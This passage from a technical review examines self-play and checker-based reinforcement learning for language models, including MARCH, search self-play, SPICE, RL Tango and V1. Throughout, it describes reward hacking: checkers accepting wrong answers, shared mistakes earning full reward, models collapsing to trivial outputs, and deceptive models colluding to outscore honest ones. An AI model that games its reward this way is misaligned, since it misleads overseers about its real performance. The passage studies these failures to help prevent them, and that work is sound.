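This result is strange because the two rewards differ only by a constant, with a pass worth exactly 1 more than a failure in both. Under GRPO, subtracting the group mean would remove the constant, and the two versions would train identically. Li and colleagues suggest that successes are rare early in training, so 0/1 provides too little contrast between different wrong answers, while −1/0 corrects them more strongly. But −1/0 also gives all wrong answers the same score. The gap must therefore come from how PPO processes the reward, or from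 chance, since each figure appears to come from one run.

The critic may be one reason that −1/0 and 0/1 rewards give different results. If it predicts roughly 0 at the start, −1/0 pushes the model away from every failure, while 0/1 reinforces only the passes. Most early rounds fail, so the model learns from more of them under −1/0. This is close to Li and colleagues' explanation, but the effect should fade as the critic learns the average reward.

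The discount is another candidate. Li and colleagues multiply the final reward by 0.998 for each token between a given point in the text and its end. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes a factor of 1, meaning no discount, as common practice for language models. With 0.998, a reward 100 tokens away keeps 82% of its value, and one 500 tokens away keeps 37%. The discount therefore weakens both rewards and penalties that come late.

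The next table shows how this could affect the incentive to be brief. Its figures are calculated from the published setting, not measured by Li and colleagues. It compares a 100-token answer containing five claims with a 500-token answer containing twenty, again assuming each claim has a 95% chance of passing.

| Average reward | −1/0, no discount | −1/0, discounted | 0/1, no discount | 0/1, discounted |
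|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Long answer | −0.64 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Without a discount, the short answer leads by about 0.4 under either scoring. With the discount, its lead shrinks to 0.05 under −1/0 and grows to 0.50 under 0/1. So −1/0 may have worked better partly because the discount happened to cancel most of the incentive to say less.

A second feature of PPO pushes in the same direction. PPO blends short-range and long-range estimates of the advantage, and a setting called lambda controls the mixture. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when lambda is below 1, PPO favours longer responses if the reward is negative and shorter ones if it is positive, even with no discount. The paper gives 0.95 as a typical value. Li and colleagues don't report the value they used.

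Length is unlikely to explain everything, because shorter answers usually do better on grounding tests and the 0/1 models did worse. Length may matter more for the checker, since a shorter response leaves it less room to state the evidence it should give before each number. This is a guess, but it would fit the larger gap when the checker is learning. Li and colleagues could test it by repeating both runs with a discount factor of 1 and publishing the length of each role's responses.

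### When both readings are wrong

Whether training with MARCH corrects a misreading or entrenches it depends on how common the misreading is at the start, because a shared mistake earns the same top reward as a shared correct answer. For example, a model might read an awkward table correctly with probability p and otherwise read one column off. This example assumes that the solver and checker, which are the same model, have the same p and make this error independently. The checker then matches a correct figure from the solver with probability p and an incorrect one with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.7, the correct reading passes more often and training strengthens it. If p is 0.4, the misreading passes 60% of the time, so training makes it more common and its pass rate rises further. Shared weights speed this up because each update can move both roles towards the same reading. Training can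 settle at either p = 1 or p = 0, and the reward is perfect in both cases.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result for majority-vote rewards, where a model answers a question several times and earns a reward for giving the most common answer. Training drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not that answer is true.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority votes improved at first. Then its reward jumped while its accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-weight model trained on science problems learned to answer 0. For one problem about a sugar solution, it correctly worked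 out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

MARCH has some protection against such a collapse. Its checker must look for each figure in the documents, and "Cannot answer" never counts as a match. Its training is also short. The model that answered 0 had trained for 846 steps, about three times as long as MARCH's longest run. The rise in grounding scores shows that no such collapse happened during MARCH's training, though smaller shared errors are still possible.

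Majority-vote rewards do not always fail, either. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when they can replace verified rewards by examining whether the reward errors across a batch have a shared component. Errors in different directions should largely cancel when the program adds up the gradients, whereas a shared component accumulates.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several safeguards for training on consensus. One method requires agreement across related questions and uses a teacher that changes slowly. Another checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

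Agreement in MARCH indicates truth only if the documents contain the answer in a form that the checker can use. This requirement is strict because the checker's prompt forbids it to infer anything that the documents don't state. If a report lists four quarterly sales figures and the solver correctly adds them up, a checker that follows its prompt has to reply "Cannot answer". The reward then discourages correct sums as well as the incorrect ones that MARCH is supposed to prevent.

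The questions must also include enough detail to identify one figure, and the two roles mustn't usually make the same mistakes. If the documents or questions are inadequate, correct answers tend to fail, which lowers the reward. But shared mistakes raise the reward, so nobody watching the training curve would notice them.

### Rewarding information instead of agreement

Economists have studied a similar problem with people, where someone wants honest reports, such as grades for student essays, but can't check them and can only compare one person's report with another's. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules for this situation. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models.

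Their method has three parts. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target is. The source's score is the improvement in that estimate:

score = log P(target, given the source) − log P(target)

If the expert gives the target a probability of 20% before reading the source and 50% after, the score is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The program repeats this for every pair of answers and every expert, and adds up the scores.

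If every model answers 0 to everything, a majority vote would give them full marks. This score would be zero if the expert's prediction already accounts for this habit, because reading another 0 would add no information. Otherwise, the expert might raise its estimate on seeing a 0 and reward the habit.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. In this equilibrium, no participant gains by being the only one to stop reporting honestly, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and prove a second theorem that instead assumes a large pool of participants and experts drawn from the same population. The second theorem's guarantee is only approximate.

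Neither theorem solves MARCH's problem. "Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes, so if the solver and checker both misread a table and report what they read, they are honest but wrong. An equilibrium also ensures only that no participant gains by changing its strategy alone, while an update to shared weights changes every role at once. Finally, copies of one model form a pool with little diversity.

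The experiments are encouraging for a different problem, deliberate deception. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million weights. Using a 7-billion-weight model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

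However, the scores are an inconsistent guide to whether an answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-weight expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-weight expert, while an ordinary judge of the larger size reached 0.24. Across groups of questions, average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56), which is closer to the problem of hallucination. In one test with four participants, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. Scoring with a smaller expert was more resistant to this. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

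*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) separates the rewards for answering and checking. Several checkers earn rewards by evaluating one another's reports, and the model that writes the answers learns from their majority verdict. Unlike in MARCH, the checkers therefore gain nothing directly by agreeing with the writer. They can still make the same mistake as one another. The paper's analysis also focuses on behaviour close to a reference policy, such as one that already reports truthfully.

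People do find loopholes in these schemes. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid better, and were less honest than people with no incentive to be truthful. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that participants can skip the evaluation whenever they can coordinate on a signal that is easy to observe, such as a text label. In MARCH, the wording of the proposer's questions could be such a signal. The paper's alternative is to compare some reports with a trusted evaluation and pay the full reward for the rest regardless. This gives stronger guarantees than many peer-prediction schemes and needs less access to the truth. For MARCH, it would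 mean paying people to check a small sample of figures against the documents.

### How checker errors grow during training

Training can make a checker's false passes more common by rewarding the answers that receive them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this increase on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A checker marked which criteria on a list each answer met. A panel of three stronger models judged the same answers but had no influence on training.

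The weak checker was GPT-4o-mini. On answers from the untrained model, it wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of medical judgements and 19.8% of science judgements. Mahmoud and colleagues then took the criteria that the checker newly credited the model with satisfying and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger checker, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

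The checker wrongly credited items in three ways, about equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. MARCH's exact comparison of numbers rules out some of these errors, but the third kind resembles the Guadeloupe case, where the checker accepted a figure for one group of patients as if it described another.

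A better checker didn't help with anything missing from the criteria. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most of the criteria rewarded including things, the reverse of MARCH's penalty for including a figure that fails to match.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain in formal terms how reward can rise while accuracy falls. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

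correct = p × (1 − q)

Suppose training raises the share of answers accepted, p, from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points, but accepted answers that are correct fall from 54% to 48% of the total. Errors can also compound, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are. All else being equal, the more common they become, the more strongly training encourages them.

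They also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record is complete, because the checker's verdicts would be identical whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Their proofs assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer, whereas MARCH's checker changes and does not accept every correct answer. But the same problem arises in MARCH, since a record of matching figures looks the same whether both readings are right or both are wrong, so someone has to check the documents to tell which is the case.

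In a deliberately simple test, Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction that audits some accepted answers against the true verdict and makes the wrong ones less probable. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2% were. A real document task offers many more ways to be wrong, so auditing a quarter may not be enough there.

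The direction of a checker's errors matters too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. To explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request, the model had to cite which of ten features had decided it. They trained the model against each of seven kinds of flawed checker for 150 steps. Training with the exact reward raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

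One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, so it didn't penalize extra citations. The model learned to cite nearly everything, and its true score fell to 0.667 while the checker's score was 0.940. Another checker used an outdated set of rules and scored answers far too low, but it mostly ranked them in the right order, and the model did about as well as with the exact reward. For the same amount of wrong ranking, checkers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A second set of runs confirmed the direction but not the size of the damage. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

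Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a checker before training against it, to see how often it prefers the worse of two answers. For MARCH, a useful pair would be a complete, correct answer and the same answer with half its figures removed. Both answers score 0 with a perfect checker, but the shorter one scores higher on average if the checker is imperfect.

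## How can a proposer that knows more than the solver set trustworthy tasks?

MARCH's proposer asks questions about an existing answer. In other designs, the proposer writes new tasks for the solver to train on, and takes the answer key from information the solver doesn't have. If the key doesn't correctly answer the question, the solver learns something false.

### Search self-play tests each question before using it

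Lu and colleagues designed search self-play for models that answer questions by searching, in this case through a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One model plays both roles. A training step works like this:

1. The program draws a true answer, such as "Castle Drogo", and gives it to the proposer along with the number of searches that the question should require.
2. The proposer searches for related facts and works backward from the answer to a question.
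3. Simple rules reject a question if it is very short, if it contains the answer, or if the proposer wrote it without searching.
4. A model tries to answer the question from the documents that the proposer found, without searching. If it fails, the program discards the question.
5. The solver receives the surviving question without the documents and makes five attempts, using the search tool.
6. The solver earns 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate.

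To write a question with the answer Castle Drogo, the proposer looked up the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then a garden he had created with the designer Gertrude Jekyll. The question was which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who had worked with Jekyll on that garden. The solver searched for the architect, then for the castle, and answered correctly.

Step 4, the document test, checks the question before step 5 trains the solver. Lu and colleagues first framed the test as a second goal for the proposer, which would try to make the solver succeed with the documents and fail without them. They found it inefficient to train on both goals at once, so they turned the test into a filter. A hypothetical scoring rule shows why using the test as a reward is risky. Suppose the proposer earned 1 point for passing the document test, plus its usual reward for stumping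 the solver. A question with a false key would fail the test but stump the solver every time, for a total of 1. A sound question that the solver always gets right would also earn 1. The reward would not favor the sound question, and the solver would be training on false keys. With a filter, the false question earns nothing and never reaches the solver. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) makes the same separation in its general model of self-play, where a gate decides which tasks enter training and a separate reward shapes what the proposer writes next.

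The reward for a rejected question also matters. It is normally 0, and training collapsed when Lu and colleagues changed it to −0.1. They train the proposer with REINFORCE, an algorithm that scales each update by the reward, so a reward of 0 changes nothing, while −0.1 makes the model less likely to repeat what it has just written. Early in training almost every question is rejected, so almost every update discouraged the proposer's current behaviour and gave little indication of what would be better. The proposer's output became more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. Meanwhile, the solver's reward kept rising because the solver was practising on the same small pool of old questions.

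Even by the end of a successful run, only about half of the questions passed, so the program has to fill the gaps in each batch. The method of filling them changed one model's average score by about 7 points. Reusing old questions from a pool that was emptied every ten steps gave 48.7%, reusing them from a pool that was never emptied gave 44.4%, and padding the batch with dummy questions gave 41.4%.

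Across the models that Lu and colleagues trained, average gains ranged from 1.8 points, for models that already had search training, to 26.4 points, for a base model with no instruction training. They describe this as improvement without supervision, but the 50,000 starting answers come from public question sets, including the training portions of two of the seven benchmarks, so the proposer starts from answers to questions that people had already thought worth asking. Most of the trained models also had help from a stronger checker, because a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, runs the document test by default. *SearchMaster* starts from unlabelled documents, so it does not need a list of answers.

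### Bad questions that pass the test

Suppose the proposer has read five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model that has only those five documents can answer by comparing birth dates. The solver, with all of Wikipedia to search, can't tell which five people the question is about. The question passes the test, the solver fails to answer it, and the proposer earns a high reward.

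Lu and colleagues also give a real case in which the proposer wrote the question "Temptations singer" for the answer "Otis Williams", although the group has had many singers. The solver answered "David Ruffin" in one attempt, which counted as wrong, and "Otis Williams" in another. A question like this can have a middling success rate just because the solver is guessing, and a reward based on difficulty scores it the same as a question that really is moderately hard.

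Their remedy is to mix unrelated documents into the test, taken from other questions in the same batch. The proposer can't see these documents in advance. If one of them describes someone born earlier, the "earliest-born" question leads to the wrong answer and fails. This probably helps less with "Temptations singer", since a random document is unlikely to mention another member of the group.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The untrained averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

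| Training | General questions (%) | Multi-hop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the document test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the test, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the test, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With the test, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the test, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the document test, self-play was barely better than no training at all, which is strong evidence that the test helps. The evidence for adding exactly four unrelated documents is weaker. On multi-hop questions, adding one did worse than adding none, and adding seven did worse than leaving out the test, so much of the variation may be noise. Lu and colleagues also chose four using the same benchmarks on which they report their results.

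### SPICE starts from a document

Liu and colleagues give the proposer a document instead of an answer. Their corpus has 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical. The proposer reads a passage, writes a multiple-choice or free-form question and takes the correct answer from the text. The solver gets only the question and has no search tool, so it has to rely on memory and reasoning. It makes eight attempts.

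The proposer's reward depends on how much the eight results vary, counting a match with the key as 1 and anything else as 0. If the solver gets a share p of them right, their variance is p(1 − p), and

reward = exp( −(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

At a pass rate of 50%, the variance is 0.25, so the exponent is zero and the reward is 1.0. At a pass rate of 7 in 8, the variance is about 0.109 and the reward is 0.37. At 100%, the variance is zero and the reward is 0.04. The formula is symmetric, so a question the solver never gets right also earns 0.04. In search self-play, such a question would earn the maximum reward, even though the solver learns nothing from it under GRPO.

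SPICE gives a badly formatted question a reward of −0.1, the same penalty that made search self-play collapse. The penalty may be harmless in SPICE because SPICE subtracts the average reward of a group of questions from each question's reward, so a valid question in a mostly invalid group is still clearly reinforced.

Liu and colleagues compared four rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base. Two come from earlier self-play systems that use no documents, Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

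| Proposer's reward | 0 of 8 right | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 at the extremes | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Threshold: 1 unless all or none are right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero: 1 − 2 × the distance of p from 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 43.6 |
| SPICE: variance | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 44.9 |

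The two rewards that peak at a 50% pass rate did best. However, the scores in the Absolute Zero row match, on all 11 benchmarks, the paper's scores for the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on programming tasks. So that row may compare two whole systems rather than two rewards. The gap between SPICE's reward and R-Zero's is only 1.3 points.

SPICE improved all four base models. The next table also includes a version in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes the questions from the documents and is not updated during training.

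| Base model | Untrained (%) | Fixed larger proposer (%) | SPICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

The gains over the untrained models range from 5.7 to 11.9 points. In three of the four cases, the fixed proposer achieved more than half of the gain. In the detailed results, SPICE's score exactly equals the best of the other scores for the same model on 19 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark. A few ties are normal, especially on small benchmarks, but 19 is unusually many, and the paper doesn't comment on them.

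In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, training raised the model's score from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them. More than half of the improvement therefore came without any outside evidence.

### Nobody rechecks the key

SPICE counts a question as valid if the program can parse it. The proposer is prompted to solve its own question, but no person or other model checks its answer key against the document. The risk of a wrong key is small when the questions are simple. For example, at step 50 of training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage gives as 3,475 km.

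By step 480, the proposer was using the same passage to ask about an alien moon of that size, which orbits at 374,000 km and perfectly eclipses a star as large as the Sun. The solver had to work out how far away the star is, and the key was 149,600,000 km. That is right, to within rounding:

(1,391,000 / 3,475) × 374,000 ≈ 149.7 million km

But the passage gives 149,600,000 km as the distance from Earth to the Sun and doesn't mention aliens. The proposer's own reasoning connects the number to the new question. So as questions become harder, the document provides less assurance that the answer key is correct.

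This affects how to read an experiment in which Liu and colleagues fixed one role at the step-200 model and tested it against later versions of the other role, using 128 documents. Later proposers lowered the fixed solver's pass rate from 55% to 35%, while later solvers raised the pass rate on the fixed proposer's questions from 55% to 85%. The rise to 85% is good evidence that the solver improved. The fall to 35% is harder to interpret, because either harder questions or a growing share of wrong answer keys would produce it. Checking a few hundred late questions against their documents by hand could show which it was.

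The variance reward gives some protection against false keys, since one that the solver never matches earns only 0.04. But a false key that the solver matches about half the time earns the full reward. Search self-play's document test would be a natural addition to SPICE. A model would get the passage along with the question, and the program would keep the question only if the model's answer matched the key. But if the model that proposed the question also did the checking, it could repeat its mistake.

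### Difficulty is a poor guide to quality

*CasePlay* (2026) applied SPICE to medical case reports and examined the questions that the solver got right exactly half the time, which earn the highest possible reward. Of these, 31.3% were low quality by a rubric that covers whether a question combines several clues, needs more than one step of reasoning, and has plausible wrong options. Training on a random sample of these questions raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on a sample without the low-quality ones raised it to 64.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that equally difficult questions can differ in their value for training.

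SPICE also kept generating questions about the most obvious facts in each report, and its questions together covered only about a third of the text. *CasePlay* assigns the proposer a point in the report to ask about and adds the rubric scores to its reward. Its final model averaged 66.2%, compared with 63.7% for SPICE. However, the solver sees the proposer's answer and reasoning when it scores the questions, which is the kind of exposure that blinding is meant to prevent.

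A search question that seems difficult can have a shortcut. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions from its own reproductions of Dr. Zero, a system that starts from a passage and rewards its proposer for difficulty. The proposer had written more than 80% of the supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and in most cases the answer was already in the starting passage. Search self-play avoids the crudest form of this problem by rejecting questions that the proposer writes without searching, but a subtler form may remain. The question about Castle Drogo seems to need two steps, but it was the last castle built in England, so a single search for a 20th-century castle in Devon might find it without using the details about the garden or the architect.

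Qian and colleagues stop rewarding difficulty and reward the need for evidence. A frozen model estimates how probable the key is when it has every passage that the question is supposed to require. It then repeats the estimate with a series of shortcuts: no passages, the starting passage alone, the results of one search, and each passage by itself. The score is

gain = log P(key, given all passages) − log P(key, given the best shortcut)

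If the probability of a one-token key is 80% with all the passages and 20% with the best shortcut, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If some shortcut does as well as the full set, the proposer gets no reward for the question's evidence. This calculation doesn't require the solver to attempt the question, so training the proposer was 7 to 10 times faster than in Dr. Zero. Accuracy on multi-hop benchmarks rose by 1.7 to 9.5 points across five models. Qian and colleagues also give the proposer a ready-made chain of linked facts, which may account for part of the improvement.

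The problem may get worse as training continues. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), proposers whose reward depends only on the solver's pass rate drift towards artificially complicated tasks that teach the solver little, and learning levels off.

### Answer keys from graphs and optimizers

A more structured source than free text can tie the answer key more closely to the question. *SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns scientific papers into a knowledge graph, whose nodes are items such as claims, figures and tables and whose links record relations such as "supports" or "contradicts". The proposer follows a path through the graph, writes a question about it and takes the key from the last node. The solver sees neither the path nor the key. On questions that require following three links, the trained model scored 60.3%, compared with 51.8% before training and 53.3%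 after self-play without rewards from the graph.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The test has only 450 questions across all path lengths, and the paper gives the full method's accuracy on two-link questions as 61.2% in one table and 44.8% in another. A model also classifies many of the links, so the graph can contain mistakes. Park and colleagues also describe adding a link when the solver earns a high reward on a path that isn't in the graph, which could make the model's own guesses part of the evidence.

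Optimization problems allow a stricter check. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Zero, in which the proposer describes a practical problem in words, such as how a factory should divide its machine time, and also writes a mathematical model of it. An outside program called an optimizer solves the mathematical model, and the result becomes the answer key. The solver sees only the description and has to reconstruct the mathematics. After training, an 8-billion-weight model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, close to the 83.9% of the best system trained on data made by humans or teacher models.

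The optimizer guarantees that the answer key is right for the mathematical model, but the written description may state a different problem. If the model allows 40 hours of machine time and the description says 50, a solver that reads the description correctly will be marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues discard problems that the solver never gets right, which should remove many such mismatches. They also discard problems that it always gets right. Their proposer earns its reward mainly for valid problems with a rich structure, so it gains nothing directly from the solver's failures.

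### Rewarding a task for what it teaches

Even a sound question with a correct key can be a waste of training time if it exercises the wrong skill. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure a task's usefulness directly. It computes the gradient that would make the solver better at the new task, and another gradient that would make it better at a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

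reward = cos( gradient on the new task, gradient on the reference problems )

The reward is 1 if both gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if learning the task would make the solver worse at the reference problems. A task is eligible only if the solver gets it right on some attempts but not all.

In the main experiment, the model practised on programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Compared with a difficulty reward, *CompassPlay* raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 points on mathematics, over three runs of each. Computing the gradients increases the compute per run from 71 to about 95 GPU-hours. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the advantage was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

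A second experiment, on theorem proving, showed that giving the proposer too much information can also cause problems. The proposer's prompt contained a theorem, and the reference was that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match the reference's gradient was to resubmit the theorem under another name, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Lowering the reward for theorems that resembled the original reduced this share to below 0.5%. In the programming experiment, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because it never saw them.

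### Does the proposer have to learn?

Several of these systems have been run with one role switched off, which gives some idea of what each role contributes. All figures are average accuracy in percent.

| System and test | Neither role learns | Solver only | Proposer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search self-play, search questions | 41.5 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 49.5 |
| OPT-Zero, optimization problems | not reported | 75.1 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
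| Difficulty reward in CompassPlay's tests, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | not reported | 56.9 |
| Difficulty reward in CompassPlay's tests, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | not reported | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | not reported | 58.4 |
| CompassPlay's reward, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | not reported | 50.4 |

When Lu and colleagues kept the proposer fixed in search self-play, the solver soon got about 90% of its questions right and had little left to learn. The solver's scores on two benchmarks rose at first and then fell, which they attribute to overfitting.

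When only the proposer was trained, average accuracy stayed about the same, at 41.7%, but accuracy on general questions rose by about 9 points and accuracy on multi-hop questions fell by more than 6. The model had practised only writing questions, so these changes in its answers must have come through the weights that the proposer and solver share. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up general skill with the search tool.

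Shared weights also make the solver-only results harder to interpret. In OPT-Zero and CompassPlay, the proposer changes as the solver learns, even when it gets no training of its own. Jiang and colleagues found that training only the solver made the proposer's problems correct more often, so a truly frozen proposer might do worse than the table suggests. UnifiedPlayers avoids this problem by giving each role its own model, and training the proposer there added about 2 points.

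CompassPlay's mathematics results suggest that training the proposer does not always help. With a difficulty reward, it did no better than training the solver alone, and only the gradient-based reward produced a gain. The solver-only figure comes from a single run, so the comparison is rough.

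## What happens when the checker learns along with the solver?

Training the proposer keeps the questions hard enough to be useful, and a similar argument applies to training the checker. If a checker stays the same while the solver improves, it may catch a shrinking share of the solver's mistakes. Suppose a checker catches 80% of crude errors and 20% of subtle ones. At first, 30% of the solver's answers contain a crude error and 10% a subtle one, so the checker catches 26 of every 40 wrong answers, or 65%. If training then reduces crude errors to 2% but leaves subtle ones at 10%, the same checker catches only 3.6 of every 12 wrong answers, or 30%.

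A checker that learns could keep up with the solver, but it needs a way to find out which of its verdicts were wrong. If it learns only from the solver's output, both can drift away from correct answers. The checker's standard also changes during training, so a rising reward no longer shows that the answers are getting better. MARCH's solver-only runs can't show whether a learning checker is riskier than a fixed one, because their checker shares the solver's weights and so changes too.

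### When an answer key marks the checker

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a system of two separate 7-billion-parameter models for math problems that have an answer key. The solver gets the problem and writes a solution in steps. The checker gets the problem and the whole solution, but not the key, and judges each step and then the solution as a whole.

The solver receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. For a solution with K steps, it also gains 1/K for each step the checker marks correct and loses 1/K for each step marked incorrect. Dividing by K removes the incentive to pad the solution with extra steps. The program computes an advantage from each reward and blends the two. Under GRPO, the weight on the checker's part shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so the checker guides the solver early on but has little influence by the end. This limits what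 the solver can gain by exploiting the checker's mistakes.

The checker receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. It seems to learn to judge individual steps even though nobody labels them. On ProcessBench, where people have marked the errors in mathematical solutions, it scored 43.9%, compared with 32.6% for an ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size and family.

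The first attempts to train this checker failed. Most early solutions were wrong, so the checker soon learned that it could usually be right by calling everything incorrect. The remedy is to weight correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers, which gives the rarer kind more weight. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, a verdict on a correct solution counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one.

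With this correction, the system did better than a solver trained on the key alone. After 200 solver updates, its accuracy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO, and 61.1% on four other reasoning benchmarks, compared with 57.6%. The gains were about the same with two other training algorithms. The most striking result, a doubling from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025, amounts to three more problems out of 30. Both systems also had the same number of solver updates, but the one with the checker needed extra computation to run and train it.

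A smaller experiment froze one role at a time. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models worked on a toy task, joining the last letter of each word in a list. With a frozen checker, the solver made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a solver that had no checker. With a frozen solver, the checker improved briefly and then stopped. So a poor checker can be worse than none, even when there is an answer key to correct it.

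### Two ways for a shared model to cheat

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4-billion-weight model as both solver and checker, using a method called V1-PairRL. The solver sees a programming problem and writes four programs, each of which earns 1 if it passes every test case and 0 otherwise. The checker sees the problem and two of the programs side by side, and scores each program from 1 to 10.

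Scoring programs in pairs can help a model choose between programs that would tie if it rated them separately. In one of the researchers' examples, an untrained model that rated 16 programs separately gave 12 of them full marks, then selected one that was too slow to pass. When the model compared the programs in pairs, it picked a faster, correct one.

To calculate the checker's reward, the program rescales each score to a number v between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one,

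reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The checker's reward is the average over the pair. The cutoff at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse by making a score of 0.5 earn nothing. Without the cutoff, the checker learned to give every program a middling score, since 0.5 always earns 0.5. A checker that is right 70% of the time would do better by committing to 0 or 1, averaging 0.7. But a checker near chance loses nothing by hedging, and an untrained one may be close to chance.

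The other failure, the empty solution loop, involves both roles. If the checker trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the solver may start writing empty or obviously broken programs. These are easy to mark as wrong, so the checker earns almost full reward. The solver earns nothing for an empty program, so the checker's reward presumably drives this change through the weights the two roles share. Once every attempt at a problem fails, all the solver's advantages are zero, so its own reward can't correct the behavior.

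To prevent this, the checker trains only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. If the solver stops writing correct programs, the checker has nothing to train on and earns nothing. But this rule also means that at least half of the programs the checker sees in training are correct, so it can always earn at least half marks by rating everything highly.

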